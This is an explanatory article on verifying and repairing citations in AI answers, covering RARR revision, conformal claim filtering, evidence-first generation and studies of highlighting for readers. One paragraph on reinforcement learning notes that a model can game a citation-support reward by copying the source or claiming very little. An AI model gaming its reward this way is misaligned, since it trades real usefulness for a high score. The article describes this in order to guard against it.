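The first step, searching the cited source for the missing detail, often works. In the clinical test, the guidelines contained most of the details missing from Claude Opus 5's quotations. For the claim about starting aspirin at 12 weeks' gestation, the editor would look for a sentence that gives the starting week. The editor should also read the text around the new passage, which may contain an exception that makes the claim less accurate than it first seemed.

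The wording of the search in the third step affects which articles it finds. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a claim that California produces the most peaches. A search using the claim itself found an article that repeated it. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

Deletion comes last because an unsupported claim may still be true. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2026) criticise existing error detectors for flagging correct statements just because the retrieved text lacks them (*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). Marking a claim as an inference works when the writer has drawn it from several sources. In the arsenic example, the answer could cite one source for the arsenic and the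 other for the kidney disease, then add that the two may be connected but neither source links them.

### The corrected drug X answer

Suppose the drug X passage is the whole source, so there is no further text to search. The passage supports a weaker version of the first two claims. The editor replaces "cuts" with the observed difference, restores "may have contributed", narrows the group to adults with type 2 diabetes and adds the finding for patients over 65. The passage has nothing on inflammation, so the editor looks for another source and, finding none, deletes that claim. The claim about the study's size and length can stay. The result is:

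> In a study of 2,400 adults with type 2 diabetes followed for a year, those who took drug X were 20% less likely to be admitted to hospital [1]. The drug may have contributed to this difference [1]. Patients over 65 showed no difference [1].

The passage entails each of these sentences. A slightly different rewrite, "Drug X may cut admissions by 20% in adults under 65", would have failed the second check. The 20% is the figure for all the adults in the study, and the passage doesn't give one for the younger group. The rewrite also suggests that the drug might account for the whole difference, but the passage suggests only that it may have contributed.

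The new answer no longer explains how the drug works. If the user asked about that, the answer should state that the source doesn't cover it.

### Automatic revision

RARR, the system that Gao and colleagues built in 2022, was an early attempt to automate this work. It took text that a language model had written without sources and revised it in four stages:

1. A language model wrote questions covering everything in the text that needed evidence.
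2. For each question, the software searched the web and kept the most relevant passage, at most four sentences long.
3. The model worked out what answer the text implied and what answer the passage implied, and compared them.
4. If they differed, the model identified the words at fault and rewrote them. The software rejected very large edits.

Gao and colleagues included worked examples of such edits in their prompts for the model. In one, the text gives 45 minutes as the time between switches in the nasal cycle, in which the nostrils take turns carrying most of the air. The passage gives about two hours, so the correction changes only the number.

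RARR's revisions modestly increased the share of sentences that human judges found fully supported, from 35.4% to 43.4% on one set of factual questions and from 13.2% to 28.3% on a set of conversations. EFEC, a rival editor, did better on the factual questions, at 48.3%, but it often shrank a paragraph to one sentence. It fully preserved the text's original intent in only 16% of cases, compared with 90% for RARR.

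Some edits added errors. One text correctly said that *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988. The model changed NBC to MeTV after the search found a page advertising the show on MeTV, a channel that broadcasts reruns. In another case, the model corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. The second check should therefore cover every sentence that depends on the changed one.

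Gao and colleagues also found that RARR tended to keep claims for which it had no evidence. Its method of comparing answers to a question can also miss claims that overstate the passage. Suppose the passage says drug X "may" reduce admissions by 20%, and the AI answer drops the "may". If the question is "By how much does drug X reduce admissions?", both seem to give 20%, and the comparison misses the difference. Newer models may edit more reliably, but a poorly chosen question would still hide the error.

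### Removing claims to meet an error rate

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed removing doubtful claims instead of rewriting them. A developer chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and the method finds how strict the filter has to be. The calibration works like this:

1. Collect the model's answers to n questions, split them into claims, and have people label each claim correct or incorrect.
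2. Give every claim a confidence score. One option is to ask the model the same question five more times and count how many of the new answers contain the claim.
3. For each answer, record the highest score that any incorrect claim received. To clear the answer of errors, a filter must remove everything up to that score.
4. Sort the n recorded scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

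For a new answer, the software keeps only the claims that score above the threshold, and a language model joins them back into prose.

Suppose nine calibration answers have recorded scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For an error rate of 20%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.70. A new answer also has a highest-scoring incorrect claim, though nobody knows which one it is. If the new question comes from the same source as the nine calibration questions, that claim's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places, the score is no higher than 0.70, so the filter removes the claim along with any other incorrect claims.

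In general, the probability that every remaining claim is correct is at least 1 − α. For an error rate α of 5%, k would be 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There are only nine scores, so no threshold is strict enough and the filter has to remove every claim. A 5% error rate requires at least 19 calibration answers.

The guarantee is an average over all questions, so the error rate can be higher on a particular subject. It also depends on the calibration set. Mohri and Hashimoto had only 50 questions per dataset, and the share of fully correct answers varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The guarantee holds only if the labels are right and the final rewriting doesn't change any claims. In these experiments "correct" meant true, so a citation checker would instead need labels showing whether the cited passage supports each claim.

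### What the filter removes

Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of fully correct short biographies by GPT-4 from about 25% to about 80% by removing roughly half of the claims. One biography of the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore lost his party and his work as a historian, and kept only his years of birth and death, his nationality, his region and his political activism.

The losses can be much greater when a model answers from retrieved documents. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested a filter on two older models and three sets of questions, with a target of 95% of answers containing no unsupported claims. The share of such answers rose from 56–76% to 96–97%. But an empty answer counts as a success, because it contains no unsupported claims. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the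 filter emptied 90.3% of the answers. Only 71.7% of the remaining answers had full support, within the range for unfiltered answers across the six tests.

In a follow-up, Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, used OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Luna and let it decide when to search again. The results at the 95% target were:

| Questions | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Remaining answers with full support |
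|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (several documents needed) | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| Natural Questions | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

On Natural Questions, 65.3% of the unfiltered answers had full support. The answers that passed the filter were much better supported, but five out of six users would have received no answer.

Part of the loss comes from the small calibration sets. With 30 answers and a 95% target, k is 30, so the threshold is the highest score in the set, and a single unsupported claim with a high score can leave most answers with no claims. The scoring method is another problem. For each passage, Rehman and Yeh multiplied its similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, and used the highest product as the claim's score. "Drug X cuts hospital admissions by 20%" is very similar to the drug X passage even though it omits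 the passage's "may". A score like this can't separate over-reading from fair paraphrase, so a threshold that removes over-readings also removes many fair paraphrases.

An entailment classifier should give a better score. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that small classifiers matched or beat the confidence scores of large language models with less than a hundredth of the computation. They also found that the guarantee can fail when the calibration data differ from the answers in use. The share of error-free answers fell below the target when they calibrated on claims from a different model, and fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored the target but left many more answers empty.

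Even with a perfect score, filtering wouldn't be a good remedy for over-reading, because it can only keep or delete a claim. It would delete the whole claim about hospital admissions when adding "may" would have corrected it.

### Selecting evidence before writing

Another way to prevent over-reading is to choose the evidence before writing the answer. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) splits the work into three steps. First, a language model copies relevant spans from the documents, and the software discards any that it can't find in the source. The model then sorts the spans into groups, one for each planned sentence. Finally, it writes each sentence using that sentence's spans and the sentences already written, and the spans become the sentence's citations.

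They compared this with ALCE's prompt, which asks a model to cite whole documents as it writes. All the results below come from Google's Gemini, and an entailment classifier judged the support:

| Task | Method | Sentences with support | Cited text per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | ALCE | 49.8% | 2,153 tokens |
| Answering questions | Evidence first | 78.7% | 65 tokens |
| Answering questions | Evidence first, planning and writing together | 89.3% | 48 tokens |
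| Summarising | ALCE | 88.7% | 844 tokens |
| Summarising | Evidence first | 79.5% | 93 tokens |
| Summarising | Evidence first, planning and writing together | 72.8% | 75 tokens |

Choosing evidence first made the citations far shorter in both tasks, but it improved support only for questions. ALCE's prompt left 26.9% of the sentences in the answers to questions without a citation, which probably explains part of its low score. In the summaries, nearly every sentence had a citation, and citing whole documents gave higher support, perhaps because they contain details that a short span leaves out.

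The method limits the text the model writes from, but the model can still change "may have contributed" to "cuts" in the last step. If the first step misses the sentence about patients over 65, the answer will probably omit it too. The extra steps also take time, and Buchmann and Gurevych chose not to test such methods because each answer requires several calls to a language model.

### Training models to cite

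Training can teach a model to cite individual sentences from a source as it writes an answer. *LongCite* (2024) describes a pipeline in which existing language models produce questions about long documents and answers with sentence-level citations. Two small models trained on these examples learned to write such cited answers in a single pass. The training also reduced unsupported statements and led the models to use more of the document.

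If training examples pair "may reduce" in a source with "reduces" in an answer, the model will learn to overstate claims in the same way. Developers should therefore check training examples as strictly as finished answers.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which a checker scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The model can exploit any reward for supported citations in the same ways as a support rate, such as by copying the source or claiming very little. The reward should also depend on whether the answer is useful, and a different checker should evaluate the trained model.

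Training is expensive, and Buchmann and Gurevych warn that it can make a model lose other abilities. They tried to improve citations without training by combining three signals: the model's own citations, the attention it gave to each document, and a search for documents similar to the answer. In tests on six models, the combination identified the right documents at least 5% better, in relative terms, than the models' own citations. Reading the attention values requires one more pass through the model and access to its internal calculations. The method helps readers find the evidence by improving the citations, but it doesn't change the wording of the answer.

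### Why a genuine quotation isn't enough

Structured interfaces such as Anthropic's Citations feature prevent a different error, in which the model invents a quotation or cites a page that doesn't exist. They do this by having the software return the cited text.

The software can guarantee that a quotation is genuine because it only has to compare the citation with the source, not with the claim. If an answer cited the sentence about the 20% difference for "Drug X saves lives", the quotation would still be genuine. Whether it supports the claim depends on what both mean, which a text search can't determine. In the clinical test, all of Claude Opus 5's quotations were genuine, but most of its claims lacked full support.

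An interface could check whether the cited passage supports each claim before displaying it, and mark or hold back claims that fail. That would catch many errors, but the checker would make mistakes, so the interface couldn't offer the same guarantee as it does for quotations. An easier measure is to ask the model for quotations that cover every point of the claim. In the clinical test, most of the models supported their claims better when asked to do this.

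### Citing during or after writing

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared systems that cite as they write with systems that add citations to a finished draft. They used the small model Llama-3.1-8B for all but one of the eight methods. Coverage is the share of the expected citations that appear in the answer, and correctness combines citation precision and recall. These are the results they highlight:

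| Dataset | During: coverage | During: correctness | After: coverage | After: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 21% | 75% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 12% | 78% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 27% | 99% | 26% |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 27% | 94% | 74% | 75% |

Two librarians also judged samples of the output. They found that every claim was supported in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and in 69% of those with citations added during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes work, and citing during writing where precision matters most.

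The evidence for that advice is weak. The paper defines coverage and citation recall almost identically. If they were identical, a system with 27% coverage could score at most 43% for correctness, even with perfect precision, so the 94% on FEVER must have been calculated some other way. The methods also differ in more than when they add citations. The most advanced system that cites afterwards searches repeatedly for evidence, and search made a large difference in both groups. On FEVER, it raised correctness from 27% to 77% for citations added during writing.

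The findings on speed also depend on which systems are compared. In this comparison, the advanced method that cites during writing was slower because it includes extra reasoning and a step to fill in missing evidence. Buchmann and Gurevych consider citing during writing faster, since a basic version needs only one call to the model.

Adding citations after the draft is complete can also cause over-reading, because the software looks for the closest source and may attach one that supports only a slightly weaker claim. The error will stay unless the system can also edit the draft. A sensible design is to cite during writing, check every claim against the passage it cites, and then repair the claims that fail.

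### Which claims people should check first

Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, so they should start where a mistake is both likely and harmful. The support label is only a rough guide to harm. In the original drug X answer, the claim about inflammation has no support, but the claim about people with diabetes could do more harm because it might lead a doctor to prescribe the drug to a 75-year-old.

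Reviewers should first check claims that someone could act on, including doses, deadlines and recommendations, even if the checker has passed them. Next they should check contradicted claims, then unsupported claims that the answer's conclusion depends on. They can leave minor background details until last. They should also check a random sample of the claims that passed.

When claims lack support, estimating how likely each one is to be true can help decide which to handle first. Fadeeva and colleagues' FRANQ method uses one technique to estimate this for statements that the retrieved text supports and another for the rest. In their tests, it detected factual errors more accurately than existing methods. A claim with a high estimate can be handled later, but it still needs a source.

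### Whether showing exact spans helps readers

Showing readers the exact evidence saves time. Slobodkin and colleagues report that their short citations roughly halved the effort of fact-checking, because people no longer had to search whole documents.

Accuracy doesn't necessarily improve. Chu and colleagues gave 30 people recruited online a set of answers with their sources, and asked whether each sentence was fit to include as written. Of the 35 sentences, 15 had only supporting evidence. The other 20 also had evidence against them, and participants should have rejected those. Each person worked with three displays, and the table shows how often they rejected the disputed sentences:

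| Display | Disputed sentences rejected |
|---|---|
| Full documents, no highlighting | 27.9% |
| Supporting sentences highlighted in green | 23.4% |
| Supporting sentences in green, contradicting ones in red | 51.9% |

Highlighting only the support didn't help people notice conflicts. Chu and colleagues suspect that it made the evidence look complete, so readers stopped looking. The drop from 27.9% to 23.4% could be chance, but the improvement from adding red highlights is too large for that. Even with the red highlights, people accepted nearly half of the disputed sentences.

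Human annotators made the highlights, so the experiment shows how much accurate highlighting can help. Software that missed some of the contradicting sentences would probably help less.

The study tested conflicting evidence, but a missing condition could mislead readers in the same way. An interface showing the drug X passage should highlight both the first sentence and the one about patients over 65. If it highlighted only the first, readers would see the 20% and might never reach the condition.
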